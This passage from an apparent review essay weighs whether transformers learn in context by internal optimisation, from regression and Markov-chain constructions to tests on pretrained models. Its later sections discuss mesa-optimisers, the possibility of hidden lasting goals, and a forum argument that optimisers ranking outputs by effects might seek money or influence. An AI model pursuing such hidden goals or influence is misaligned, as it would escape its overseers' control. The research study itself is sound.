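Running the optimisation to the end would make the estimate worse. The likelihood is highest at $\lambda=(1,0)$, which is a very confident conclusion to draw from two tokens. If all values of $\lambda$ are equally likely beforehand, the Bayesian average is about (0.552, 0.448), almost exactly the result of the single step. D'Angelo and Flammarion proved that the two agree closely in general when there is little evidence and $\eta=1/(m+1)$. With longer sequences, a single step falls short of the Bayesian answer and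 a few more steps help, but continuing until the likelihood stops rising again overshoots it.

Their construction takes one step in three layers. The first layer's attention weights give the probability that each earlier token produced the current one, the second layer averages these over the sequence, and the third applies a softmax to the averages to get $\lambda$. Trained three-layer transformers, including standard ones, matched the construction in accuracy and attention patterns. However, the researchers simplified the training by using squared error and scoring only the last token of each sequence.

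A single step from a fixed starting point amounts to adding up fractional counts and applying a softmax, so "soft counting" describes it as well as "optimisation" does. A second step would be different, because it would have to reassign the counts using the new $\lambda$. Five-layer transformers performed about as well as two steps of mirror descent, but D'Angelo and Flammarion present this only as a comparison of accuracy. Looking for the reassigned counts inside those networks would help test whether they carry out a second step.

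Formal languages, which Akyürek and colleagues studied in 2024, are a natural next step because counting fails on some of them. Suppose a string of *a*s and *b*s may end only after an even number of *b*s. The last three tokens may be *aaa* whether the number of *b*s is even or odd, and no fixed window of recent tokens is enough to tell whether the string can end. A machine with two states can keep track. To learn such a machine from examples, a transformer would have to choose among discrete sets of rules, with no obvious gradient to follow. For many simpler languages, though, the last few tokens determine what can come next, so counting would be enough.

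### The problems by strength of evidence

The table starts with the strongest evidence. "Accuracy" means that small trained transformers predict about as well as the method, though they may do so by a different mechanism.

| Problem | Internal loss | Method and depth | Strongest evidence | Best description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated tokens | None | Copy what followed a match; two layers | Pretrained language models | Copying |
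| Linear regression | Squared error | Gradient or faster steps; one or more layers | Weights of one-layer models, predictions of deeper ones | Optimisation |
| Markov chains | None needed | Smoothed counts; two layers | Attention patterns in small trained models | Counting |
| Mixtures of earlier tokens | Negative log-likelihood | One mirror-descent step; three layers | Attention patterns in small trained models | Soft counting |
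| Classification by nearest centre | Cross-entropy | One kernel gradient step; one layer | Predictions and weights of small trained models | Weighted vote |
| Choosing a ridge penalty | Squared error on examples set aside | Compare several fits; three extra layers | Accuracy | Optimisation, then selection |
| Sparse regression | Squared error plus $\lambda\sum_j\lvert w_j\rvert$ | Gradient step and shrinkage; one layer per step | Accuracy | Optimisation |
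| Two-layer networks | Squared error, for example | Gradient steps; two layers each | Accuracy | Optimisation |
| Logistic regression | Logistic loss | Gradient steps; one layer each | Accuracy | Optimisation |
| Fine-tuning a transformer | Next-token cross-entropy | Approximate gradient steps; depth grows with each | Construction | Optimisation |

Apart from linear regression, the evidence from trained networks is strongest for problems where "optimisation" describes the solution least well. This may partly be because researchers can inspect one-step algorithms in shallow networks much more easily than long computations in deep ones. Still, the case for extending the regression results to richer problems rests mostly on constructions and on the accuracy of trained networks. For the problems in the lower rows of the table, "optimisation" describes the proposed algorithm, and trained networks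 may well use a different one.

### What language adds

None of these problems contains phrases nested inside other phrases. In "the keys to the cabinet are missing", the structure of the sentence makes the verb agree with "keys" rather than the nearer noun, "cabinet". The mixture model can only give each distance one fixed weight throughout the sequence. Researchers have tested language models on hierarchical synthetic sequences, but those tests identified which attention heads the models need and did not identify a loss that the models reduce.

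Words also refer to things outside the text. The mixture task comes closest to capturing this because it combines a table stored in the weights with probabilities inferred from the context. But the table only relates tokens to other tokens, so the task does not settle the forum critic's doubt about prompts on capital cities.

Instructions are perhaps the largest gap. "Translate this into French" sets a task without giving any examples, so a loss that sums over examples has nothing to sum. The internal fine-tuning described by Panigrahi and colleagues could still run, because it can train on any text, including the instruction. But a gradient step on the instruction would mainly make its words more likely, which is not the same as translating.

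## What tests on pretrained language models have found

Direct tests on pretrained language models have neither confirmed nor ruled out internal optimisation. The earliest tests compared learning from a prompt with fine-tuning, which trains the model's own weights further on the task. Most of the similarities they found turned out to be weak or uninformative. The regression experiments suggest a different hypothesis, in which the optimiser fits a small temporary model without changing the transformer's weights. More recent work shows that language models can learn unfamiliar numerical functions from a prompt, but it doesn't show how.

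### Prompting as implicit fine-tuning

The paper that the forum critic objected to most strongly is by Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?* They proposed that a GPT model learns from the examples in a prompt as if someone had fine-tuned it on them. Their argument removes the softmax from attention, so that a head's output for a query vector $q$ splits into two parts:

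$$\Big(\underbrace{\sum_j v_jk_j^\top}_{\text{query text}}+\underbrace{\sum_i v_ik_i^\top}_{\text{examples}}\Big)q=(W_0+\Delta W)\,q$$

Without examples in the prompt, the attention head would apply only $W_0$, and the examples add $\Delta W$. Fine-tuning the matrices that produce keys and values also adds a change to $W_0$, so Dai and colleagues call the example tokens' values "meta-gradients" and describe prompting with examples as implicit fine-tuning.

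The parallel leaves out the prediction error. An example that the model already predicts perfectly adds nothing to a gradient step on squared error, but it still adds $v_ik_i^\top$ to the sum above.

The paper's experiments are therefore more important than its algebra. Dai and colleagues used two GPT models, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters, on six classification datasets. Three contain reviews to sort by sentiment (SST2, SST5 and MR), and the others involve telling subjective from objective sentences (Subj), sorting news by topic (AGNews) and judging whether one statement follows from another (CB). Each model received up to 32 examples in its prompt. For comparison, the team fine-tuned the key and value matrices on the same examples, once each and in the same order, then tested the model without a prompt. They measured four kinds of similarity, averaged over the datasets:

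| Measure | 1.3B | 2.7B | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries corrected by fine-tuning that the prompt also corrected | 85.6% | 89.4% | None |
| Cosine similarity of the changes in attention output | 0.186 | 0.225 | About 0 for random changes |
| Cosine similarity of the attention weights within the query | 0.442 | 0.434 | 0.338 and 0.355 before fine-tuning |
| Rank correlation of attention to the example tokens | 0.193 | 0.214 | About 0 for random weights |

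Any accurate method would get high scores like those in the first row. For example, on Subj, the smaller model with a prompt correctly answered 90.0% of all queries and 87.2% of the queries that fine-tuning had corrected. The cosine similarities are well above chance for vectors with so many dimensions, but a similarity of 0.186 means that the two changes point about 79 degrees apart.

A more basic problem is that prompting improved accuracy much more than fine-tuning did. If prompting is a form of fine-tuning, it is much more effective than the form tested. Averaged over the six datasets, the smaller model scored about 55% without examples, 64% after fine-tuning and 75.5% with a prompt. On SST2, fine-tuning raised its accuracy from 70.5% to only 73.9%, while the prompt raised it to 92.7%.

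Dai and colleagues also used their theory to design a new kind of attention. Optimisers often add momentum, a running average of past gradients, so the team added a running average of past values to each attention head's output. In language models with 350 million parameters, this lowered perplexity from 15.14 to 15.02 and raised average few-shot accuracy from 51.9% to 54.7%. But the running average also gives recent tokens more influence, which they note is known to help language models, so the improvement is weak evidence for their theory.

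### How untrained networks scored

Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, repeated the comparison on the 1.3-billion-parameter model and added a baseline, the same network with random weights. An untrained network cannot learn from a prompt, so any similarity between its prompted and fine-tuned states must come from the architecture or the measurement method.

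They also found a flaw in the measure for attention outputs. Dai and colleagues had scaled every output vector to length one before calculating how much it changed. Suppose the output without examples is $(1,0,0)$, the prompt adds $(0,\sqrt3,0)$ and fine-tuning adds $(0,0,\sqrt3)$. These two changes are at right angles, so their similarity should be 0. After scaling, they become

$$\Big(-\tfrac12,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2},0\Big)\quad\text{and}\quad\Big(-\tfrac12,0,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\Big)$$

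which have a cosine similarity of 0.25. That is higher than either average in the original paper. The size of the effect depends on the size of the changes, but it was substantial in practice, since dropping the scaling lowered the average similarity from 0.187 to 0.102.

The original measure for attention weights had a different weakness. It compared the weights themselves, which can be similar simply because neither process moved them far from their starting values. Deutch and colleagues compared the changes instead. With both corrections, the trained and untrained networks scored as follows:

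| Measure | SST2 | SST5 | MR | Subj | CB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention output, trained | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Attention output, untrained | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Attention weights, trained | 0.15 | 0.31 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Attention weights, untrained | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.26 |

On attention outputs, the untrained network scored at least as well as the trained one on four of the five datasets. This greatly weakens the original result, because a network that has learned nothing produces the same similarity. The results for attention weights are more mixed. The trained network scored much higher on SST5 and somewhat higher on Subj, so the paper's general claim that untrained models score at least as well as trained ones is too strong.

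### Why prompting and fine-tuning use the layers differently

Deutch and colleagues also identified a structural difference that exists whichever measure is used. When a model processes a prompt, information moves up through the layers, so the examples can affect layer 5 only through the outputs of layers 1 to 4. Fine-tuning first runs the model to the top layer, calculates the loss and then passes gradients back down, so the update to layer 5 depends on the weights of every layer above it. A single forward pass cannot get this information to layer 5 before that layer runs.

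They tried to strengthen the analogy with a version of gradient descent that respects the order of the layers. It predicts the next token directly from each layer's output and updates that layer using only the loss on that prediction. Over all six datasets, this raised the similarity of attention outputs from 0.102 to 0.167 and the similarity of changes in attention weights from 0.267 to 0.336. These scores are still low, and the modified procedure also produced larger gradients, which might have raised the scores for reasons unrelated to the order of the layers.

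None of this counts against the mechanism in the regression networks, as Deutch and colleagues stress. In those networks, the gradient is that of a shallow model of the examples, usually a linear one, and a layer can calculate it from the outputs of the layers below. "Gradient descent" refers to such different procedures in the two lines of work that evidence against one is hardly evidence against the other. Their results weaken only the idea that a prompt has the same effect as fine-tuning the language model itself.

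### Ten orders of the same eight examples

Shen and colleagues raised conceptual objections and also compared the effects of prompting and fine-tuning on LLaMA-7B. In one test, they prompted the model with eight examples from AGNews in ten orders and recorded how much its probabilities for the next token varied. They then fine-tuned the model on the same examples in the same ten orders, using ordinary gradient descent, stochastic gradient descent (which uses a few examples at a time) and Adam. The order had a much larger effect on the prompted model than on any of the fine-tuned ones. GPT-J and Qwen-7B gave similar results.

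The comparison somewhat favours this outcome. Fine-tuning ran for up to 200 passes over the examples, with measurements every 20, and the effect of example order shrank as training continued. A language model processes its prompt only once, so fine-tuning with one pass, as Dai and colleagues did, would have been a fairer comparison.

More importantly, an optimiser need not ignore order. Suppose a temporary model predicts $y=wx$ from a starting weight of 0, and the prompt contains two conflicting examples, (1, 2) and (1, 4). Three ways of fitting $w$ give these results:

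| Method | (1, 2) first | (1, 4) first |
|---|---|---|
| One step on the average loss, size 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| One step per example, size 0.5 | 2.5 | 2 |
| Exact least squares, with half weight on the earlier example | 3.33 | 2.67 |

Order sensitivity rules out only the first of the three methods, full-batch gradient descent, because the other two depend on the order of the examples. Deutch and colleagues mention the second in their reply to Shen and colleagues. The third finds the exact minimum of a loss that gives more weight to recent examples, as MesaNet's does. Order sensitivity is just as much a problem for the simplest form of the Bayesian view, in which the model multiplies the likelihoods of independent examples, because the product is the same in any order.

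### Differences in what the models predict

Shen and colleagues then compared the predictions in more detail on AGNews, SST-2, CB and RTE, a second inference dataset, with one to eight examples. One measure was the overlap between the ten most likely next tokens after prompting and after fine-tuning. This overlap was consistently smaller than when they compared the predictions from two prompts with the same examples in different orders.

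A low overlap score does not show that prompting and gradient descent are different algorithms, because the measure is also sensitive to many details of training. When the team compared fine-tuned models with each other, using different learning rates and numbers of passes, most pairs also had little overlap. By this standard, two runs of gradient descent would usually count as different algorithms.

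After fine-tuning on eight examples, LLaMA-7B reached 42% accuracy on AGNews and 49% on SST-2. It needed 512 examples to reach 69% and 75%, roughly what prompting achieved with far fewer. The gap between the two methods changed little across four models, from GPT-2 XL with 1.5 billion parameters to LLaMA-7B. Shen and colleagues suggest that the prompted model may recognise the task and apply what it learned in pretraining. That is plausible for sorting news stories, but an internal optimiser could also succeed with few examples if it only had to fit a small model to good features already learned in pretraining.

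They also tested this possibility by fine-tuning only part of LLaMA. Since nobody knows where an internal model might be, they chose the value matrix of one layer, either near the top or in the middle, and found similar gaps. This test is quite weak because an internal optimiser could be in other layers or spread over several. It would also reduce a loss on internal features, whereas the experiment reduced the loss on the model's final output.

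### A context as a rank-one change to the weights

A mathematical result from Google researchers seems at first to settle the matter in favour of implicit learning. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, proved that a context has exactly the same effect on a transformer block's output as a certain change to the block's weights. A block consists of an attention layer followed by a feed-forward layer, whose first operation is to multiply its input by a matrix $W$. Let $f$ be the vector that reaches $W$ when the model processes the query alone, and $g$ the vector that reaches it when the context comes first. Then the required change is

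$$\Delta W=\frac{W(g-f)f^\top}{\lVert f\rVert^2},\qquad\text{so that}\qquad (W+\Delta W)f=Wf+W(g-f)=Wg$$

The change has rank one, meaning it is a column vector times a row vector. Of all the matrices that satisfy the equation, it has the smallest sum of squared entries.

For instance, let $W=(2,3)$, $f=(1,1)$ and $g=(2,1)$. The product is $W \cdot f = 5$ without the context and $W \cdot g = 7$ with it. The formula gives $\Delta W=(1,1)$, and the new weights $(3,4)$ give 7 for $f$. A second query with $f=(1,-1)$ gives −1 under both the old and the new weights, so this patch has no effect on it, even if the context would have changed that answer too. In general, each query needs its own patch, whereas fine-tuning produces one set of weights for all queries.

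*A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) extended the result to every position in the sequence, to blocks beyond the first and to the arrangement of normalisation layers that most language models use. The connections that carry a block's input around its layers in such models require a change to a bias vector as well as to $W$. Changing the bias adds a fixed vector to the activations, which is also how researchers use function vectors. The generalisation could be used to calculate these implicit changes for models trained on language, but Innocenti and Achour checked it only on small transformers trained on linear regression.

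The generality of the theorem limits what it can explain. It holds for any prompt, including one with nothing to learn from, and for any weights, including random ones. It holds even if a recurrent layer replaces attention, because the equation needs only two vectors, $f$ and $g$, with $f$ nonzero. It is a fact about matrices, so it would also be true of a model that copied, looked up stored answers or wrote nonsense.

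### Why formal equivalence is not evidence

Dherin and colleagues go a step further and add the context one token at a time. Each new token changes the implicit weights a little, and they show that these changes take the form of gradient descent, with a different loss at each step. They also point out the weakness in this themselves, calling the gradient form "an algebraic consequence of the additive structure of the weight updates". If $G_i$ is the change at step $i$, then for any step size $h$

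$$W_{i+1}=W_i+G_i=W_i-h\,\nabla_W\Big[-\tfrac1h\,\mathrm{tr}(G_i^\top W)\Big]$$

where $\mathrm{tr}(G_i^\top W)$ multiplies the matching entries of $G_i$ and $W$ and adds up the results. The expression in square brackets is a linear loss, and its gradient is $-G_i/h$ everywhere. The equation is true whatever $G_i$ is.

Suppose the correct weight is 2 and a process moves its weight from 0 to 5 and then to −3. With a step size of $h=1$, this is gradient descent on the loss $-5w$ followed by gradient descent on the loss $8w$. Neither loss has a minimum, and the process ends further from the correct weight than it started. The losses are derived from the steps, so they cannot explain why the process took them.

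The hypothesis that a network performs gradient descent on squared error is testable. If the weight starts at 0, the example is (1, 2) and the step size is 0.5, gradient descent has to move the weight to 1, and any other result refutes the hypothesis. The single-layer regression network of von Oswald and colleagues passed a test of this kind.

Dherin and colleagues give two reasons to think that their implicit changes amount to learning. The first is that, for linear attention with specially chosen weights, the changes reproduce one step of gradient descent on squared error, as in the earlier constructions. This again shows that suitable weights exist. The second is an experiment on a transformer trained on linear regression. Fine-tuning its feed-forward weights on the examples in a prompt lowered the loss in much the same way as supplying those examples in the prompt, and the explicit and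 implicit changes pointed in similar directions. The experiment could have had a different result, so it is better evidence than the theorem, but the network was trained on regression prompts, not text.

They also tested whether one patch can serve many queries. In a single-layer regression transformer, they calculated separate patches for up to 100 queries and fitted one fixed change in weights to all of them. As the number of queries grew, the fixed change became a good substitute for the context on queries it had not been fitted to. A reusable patch is much closer to a temporary model of the examples than a patch for a single query is, though it could also represent a task that the network had only recognised. The team has not reported such a test on a language model.

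### Random functions written as text

Akata, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models*, tested pretrained models on problems much closer to the regression experiments. They drew functions from Gaussian processes, which are probability distributions over functions. The kernel determines how strongly the outputs at two inputs are related, and so how smooth the functions are. They used one kernel that gives very smooth functions and one that gives jagged ones, each with a short and a long range of correlation.

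The inputs had one to four dimensions. Each prompt listed up to 49 inputs with their noisy outputs, written as ordinary numbers, and asked for the output at a new input. The main experiments used Qwen-3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters. The team compared their errors with two references. One was Gaussian-process regression, which makes the best possible predictions if it has the correct kernel and noise level. For a new input $x_*$, it predicts

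$$k_*^\top(K+\sigma^2I)^{-1}y$$

where $y$ contains the outputs so far, $K$ and $k_*$ contain the kernel values among the old inputs and between them and the new one, and $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance. The other reference was the expected error of copying the output of the nearest earlier input.

The models' errors were well below the nearest-neighbour reference and generally approached those of Gaussian-process regression as the number of examples grew. The two larger models did better than the smallest but did not differ significantly from each other. The functions were random, so the models could not have memorised them from their training text. This result is therefore stronger evidence against the idea that prompts only select stored tasks than the 16-dimensional classification test, in which Codex had modest success.

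Some of the comparisons may be less demanding than they appear. The paper gives both the functions and the noise a variance of 0.001. If those figures are right, a model that always answered zero would have an error variance of 0.002. Copying the nearest output could never do better than that, even with a perfect match, because the copied value and the new one each contain separate noise. A model would then only need to learn that the outputs cluster around zero to beat the nearest-neighbour reference. The stated variance may be a misprint, since the rewards in a later experiment imply outputs spread over a range of about 1. A larger variance would make the reference harder to beat.

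Other results also suggest that the references need care. With short correlation ranges and only a few examples, the models had lower errors than Gaussian-process regression, which should be impossible on average if that reference were optimal. The team also found that errors were not noticeably different for one-dimensional and four-dimensional inputs. They consider this impressive, but the same would happen if the models' answers stayed close to the average output.

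### Why a good learning curve does not identify the mechanism

Even if the models do predict almost as well as Gaussian-process regression, several algorithms could produce that result. The formula above is ridge regression in the features that the kernel defines, so the same optimisation methods and Bayesian descriptions apply as for ordinary ridge regression. A model could also come close by taking a weighted average of the outputs for nearby inputs, without fitting anything.

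The nearest-neighbour reference rules out only the crudest form of copying. Suppose there are several earlier inputs so close to the new one that the function hardly changes between them. Copying one output gives an error variance of $2\sigma^2$, because both it and the target contain noise. Averaging $m$ of them gives

$$\sigma^2\Big(1+\frac1m\Big)$$

With five neighbours this is $1.2\sigma^2$, close to the minimum of $\sigma^2$ for any method. Dragutinović and colleagues showed with single-layer classifiers that softmax attention is well suited to such averaging. Akata and colleagues conclude that the models fit complex functions in their attention matrices, but did not examine the models' attention or any other internal activity.

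Their attempt to infer the models' assumptions from the models' answers shows how hard this kind of inference is. They calculated how probable the answers would be under Gaussian processes with different kernels. For one-dimensional inputs, the jagged kernel fitted best, even when the functions were smooth. They then applied the same analysis to predictions they had made using Gaussian-process regression with the smooth kernel. The jagged kernel again fitted best, so the method misidentified a known algorithm. A jagged kernel allows for a wider range of answers, so it penalises wrong ones less. A correction reduced this bias in some cases.

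## What an internal optimiser in a language model would be optimising

The best-supported objective for an internal optimiser is fit to the tokens in the context, as in the regression experiments. Text prediction might also produce optimisers with other objectives, some of which would matter much more for safety. Suppose a prompt contains the record of someone playing a simple computer game, with every move and the points it earned. An optimiser inside the model could have any of four kinds of objective, listed here from the best supported to the most speculative:

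| Objective | In the game record | What would represent it | How long it would last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit to the tokens in context | How well a temporary model predicts the moves and points so far | Fast weights and their errors | One prompt |
| A value estimated from the context | The points that each possible move should lead to | An estimate for each move, updated after each reward | One prompt |
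| The goal of a character or author | What this player wants, perhaps to lose on purpose | A representation of the goal that steers predictions of the player's moves | As long as the text follows that person |
| A lasting goal of the model's own | Something the model pursues whoever is playing | A criterion that stays the same across unrelated texts | Every prompt |

We cannot tell from a model's behaviour which of these it has. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish the mesa-objective from the behavioural objective, which is the goal an observer would infer from what a system does. Even a system that optimises nothing, such as a bottle cap, has a behavioural objective. A model that plays the game well has the behavioural objective of scoring points, but it might score them by following memorised rules.

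### Conditions that favour internal optimisers

In *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues discuss which tasks and training methods make internal optimisers likely. Varied tasks favour such optimisers, as in the paper's toy model, and text is easily varied enough.

Pressure for compact solutions also favours general methods. A general method for finding paths can be described in fewer words than a list of every turn in a long maze. If training favours short descriptions strongly enough, it could produce a path-finder even when the training data contain only one maze. Language models are under some of this pressure because they cannot store all their training text. The larger OLMo3 model had trained on roughly 68 tokens per parameter when Wen and colleagues tested it.

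For text, the most important factor may be that the data includes human behaviour, which regression prompts do not. People choose their words and actions for reasons, so predicting them can require reasoning about what people want and how they might get it. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that a system that can reason about optimisation in this way could reuse the same machinery to optimise.

Other conditions make an internal optimiser less likely. A transformer's fixed number of layers favours heuristics learned in training, though memory would ease this limit by letting a network save intermediate results. In a forum debate, one participant pointed out that a transformer can recompute from the text whatever a recurrent network would have stored. The transformer does have the same information, but the recomputation still has to fit into its layers. A longer chain of steps has to pass through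 tokens that the model writes, which makes part of the optimisation external.

Hubinger and colleagues also conjectured that the smallest circuit that solves a problem cannot be a mesa-optimiser, since it would contain only the results of a search. Forum participants offered counterexamples, including one in which the circuit has to simulate an agent that searches. If that counterexample is right, a compact predictor of people who plan might have to do some planning itself.

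Engineers can build an optimiser into the architecture, as they did in MesaNet. Learning another one during training would then improve the network's performance less.

These considerations are all theoretical, and Hubinger and colleagues expected mesa-optimisers mainly in systems more advanced than those of 2019. They also provide little evidence about what the objective would be. A least-squares fit to the context is compact and adapts to each new sequence, so it satisfies the first two conditions as well as a planner would. Only the need to model people is a specific reason to expect text prediction to involve representing goals.

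### Optimisers of fit

In an online argument about what the regression results mean for safety, one participant called them strong evidence that mesa-optimisers exist in practice. Another replied that the usual worries depend on what a system optimises. A system that ranks its outputs by their effects on the world may favour outputs that gain it money or influence, because these help with almost any goal. A least-squares fit only compares predictions with labels, so gaining influence would not improve the fit.

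The defenders answered that ordinary gradient descent does not seek power either, yet nobody denies that it is an optimiser. Because training does produce internal optimisation in small networks, they also thought the results refuted one argument against mesa-optimisers, that such a structure is too inefficient or awkward for training to find.

The regression networks do not plan, but that does not limit what other training might produce. The defenders' existence proof holds, but it comes from prompts that leave a network few ways to succeed without optimising. It also does not rule out a possibility the defenders themselves acknowledged, that training may favour optimisers that improve predictions over optimisers that pursue consequences.

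A third participant doubted that the regression layers are optimisers, because nobody could redirect their fixed formula to another loss. Someone replied by asking whether a circuit would qualify if the prompt could switch it between three losses, or if changing a single internal parameter could. The participants found no sharp boundary between optimisers and other circuits, and there may not be one.

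This matters for language because prompts can change what counts as a good answer. One user wants the shortest possible summary, while another wants every detail kept. A layer with a fixed squared-error formula cannot determine which loss applies. The construction by Bai and colleagues, which chooses between linear and logistic regression, solves a small part of this problem, but its only options are two losses that its designers supplied.

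### Search and control

A system that searches compares candidates by some criterion and acts on the best one. A controller responds directly to the current situation with an action that moves it towards a target. For example, a thermostat switches on the heating when the room is cold, without comparing alternatives. Hubinger and colleagues' definition covers only search, and participants in a forum debate asked whether learned controllers should worry people too.

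The debate began with networks trained by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for its actions. Some of these networks kept improving on new problems after researchers had fixed their weights. In a typical problem, called a bandit, the network repeatedly chooses between slot machines with unknown payouts. It tries several and then stays with the best. Some readers concluded that training had created a second reinforcement-learning algorithm inside the network.

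Sceptics found it unremarkable that a network can improve at a bandit task while its weights stay fixed. Any good strategy for a bandit has to depend on earlier payouts, just as any good player of Pong has to look at the ball, so they considered the improvement almost no evidence that the network searches.

A weather-prediction example from the debate shows why the boundary is hard to draw. If rain always lasts two days, the system can store that rule. If the length of wet spells varies, it has to track how long the current spell has lasted. If the pattern drifts, so that rain sometimes alternates with sun and sometimes persists for weeks, a good predictor has to work out the current pattern from recent days. It then closely resembles a general learning algorithm, but at every stage the system only predicts tomorrow's weather from past weather, and it may never compare candidates.

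One side thought controllers were less dangerous because they do not plan with a model of the world. The other replied that a learned reinforcement-learning algorithm might count as a controller and still adapt to new situations in clever ways. This seems a fair objection to treating the absence of search as a guarantee of safety. But the distinction still affects what we can conclude from evidence, because a network may reliably move toward a target without comparing alternatives.

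### Rewards inferred from the prompt

A network can learn to seek reward in context even though it is trained only to predict actions. Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, trained transformers on records of interaction from many tasks. For each record, the network had to predict the best action in a given state. On new problems, the trained networks explored when they could gather more data and acted cautiously when they could not, although nobody had explicitly trained them to do either.

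Lin, Bai and Mei (2023), in *Transformers as Decision Makers*, explain why. They proved that, with enough data and a large enough network, this kind of training produces the expert's average behaviour given what the network can observe:

$$\pi(a\mid\text{history})=\mathbb{E}\big[\pi_{\text{expert}}(a)\ \big|\ \text{history}\big]$$

The average covers all the environments that could have produced the history. Suppose the expert knows which of two slot machines is better and always picks it. If the payouts so far make the left machine better with probability 0.7, the network picks it 70% of the time. This method is called Thompson sampling, and it explores because it sometimes picks the machine that currently looks worse. The network therefore explores as a by-product of predicting an expert who has information the network lacks.

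Lin and colleagues also constructed transformers that approximate standard algorithms. One of these, LinUCB, shows how a value estimate can build on a fit. Each action is a vector $a$ with expected reward $a^\top w$. The algorithm estimates $w$ by ridge regression on past actions and rewards, and then chooses the action with the highest

$$a^\top\hat w+\beta\sqrt{a^\top(S+\lambda I)^{-1}a}$$

where $S$ is the sum of $a_ia_i^\top$ over past actions. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty. Take two separate slot machines, with $\lambda=1$ and $\beta=2$. Machine A has paid 500 points in 99 tries, so its estimate is $500/100=5$ and its bonus is $2/\sqrt{100}=0.2$. Machine B has paid 18 points in 3 tries, which gives an estimate of $18/4=4.5$ and a bonus of $2/\sqrt4=1$. The algorithm picks B, with 5.5 against 5.2. The ridge regression is the kind of internal optimisation already familiar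 from the small networks. Ranking actions by the reward they should bring is new.

The guarantees hold only if the expert's choices are similar enough to those of the algorithm that collected the data. More importantly, the expert determines what the network pursues. If the expert always picked the worst machine, the same training would produce a network that seeks low rewards. Ordinary text contains many accounts of trial and error, but it rarely marks the best action at each step.

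For a model trained on text, the main evidence is from Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*. They studied Meta's Llama 3 70B. Temporal-difference learning keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the total future reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$, and corrects it by a fraction of the error

$$\delta=r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)$$

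Here $r$ is the immediate reward, $s'$ is the next state and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. Suppose a first move has an estimated value of 3. It gives no immediate reward but leads to a state where the best move is worth 9. With $\gamma=0.99$, the error is $0+8.91-3=5.91$, and a learning rate of 0.1 raises the estimate to 3.59. A learner that used only immediate rewards would lower it to 2.7.

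Llama played a game with this structure, in which only the second of two moves earned points. Over 30 rounds, with random moves in the first seven, it often learned the best strategy. A temporal-difference learning model fitted its choices better than a model that used only immediate rewards (negative log-likelihoods of 2,729 and 2,864, where lower is better). The version of Llama with 8 billion parameters did no better than chance at the game.

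Demircan and colleagues then used sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that break activations down into features of which few are active at once. One feature in layer 34 had a correlation of 0.58 with the temporal-difference error. Setting it to zero made Llama play worse and less like a temporal-difference learner. Removing the feature least correlated with the error did not make Llama play less like a temporal-difference learner. This is fairly impressive causal evidence, though a correlation of 0.58 accounts for only about a third of the variance. The team also averaged the error over the last four transitions because that gave a good fit, which may slightly overstate the result.

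Two further experiments make it harder to describe the signal as the pursuit of reward. In one, Llama predicted another agent's moves in a small grid. It did better when the prompt gave the agent's true rewards than when it gave random ones, and removing error-like features reduced its accuracy. Any values it represented there belonged to the agent it was predicting. In the other experiment, which had no rewards, Llama predicted the next object name in a list generated by a random walk on a hidden network. Some features again tracked a temporal-difference error, but for predicting which objects would come up soon (a correlation of 0.60, against 0.18 for a simpler measure of surprise). Removing one of these features lowered accuracy from 24.3% to 18.9%, compared with a best possible score of about 25%.

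Such a signal therefore seems to help with prediction in general. In the first game, Llama chose actions to earn points after the prompt had called it an "optimal reinforcement learning agent" and told it to collect them. The objective came from the prompt, and nothing in the experiment suggests that it persisted outside that prompt. Demircan and colleagues used only one model for these analyses and did not identify the circuit that computes the error.

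### The goals of characters and authors

It is easier to predict what someone will do next with information about their goal. Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025) tested whether networks learn to represent such goals through next-step prediction in *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*. They trained small networks from scratch on records of agents that visited coloured locations in a certain order. Some agents moved around a grid and others controlled a simulated four-legged robot. The records contained observations and actions, but no rewards or labels for the agents' goals.

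In the grid world, linear probes could read the agent's current subgoal from the network's activations, and they became more certain as the agent moved. This is what one would expect if the network infers a hidden goal in the way that Xie and colleagues described. To find out whether the network could also act on such a goal, the team added a simple controller near its middle layer, which changed the activations $e$ by

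$$e\leftarrow e+U^{(g)}e$$

They trained one controller, a matrix $U^{(g)}$, for each subgoal $g$ and left the network's own weights fixed. When they switched on these controllers in the right order, the network had a high success rate at completing sequences of visits that were in new orders and longer than any in its training.

This is strong evidence that predicting goal-directed behaviour can give a network representations of goals that someone can use to direct it. The result resembles the redirection that the forum sceptic asked for. But the researchers supplied the goals, and the network on its own kept imitating the agents in its data. It could also have headed for the blue location through control alone, without comparing routes. And a few coloured locations are a much simpler set of goals than those of people in novels or emails.

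The most direct evidence in language models concerns rhyme. The best-known case comes from researchers at Anthropic, and *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) takes it as a starting point. In 2025 the Anthropic researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a line about a man who saw a carrot and "had to grab it", and it added a line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the line tended to end in "habit", and the words leading up to it changed too. They also inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" into 25 other poems, and the line ended in the inserted word 70% of the time. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined.

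*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) contrasts planning with improvisation, in which a model chooses the rhyme only when it reaches the end of the line. Being able to decode the rhyme early does not rule out improvisation, so *Where's the Plan?* (2026) looks for places in the network where replacing the activations with those from a different rhyme changes the output. Hanna and Ameisen also require the planned word to shape the words before it, which they call backward planning.

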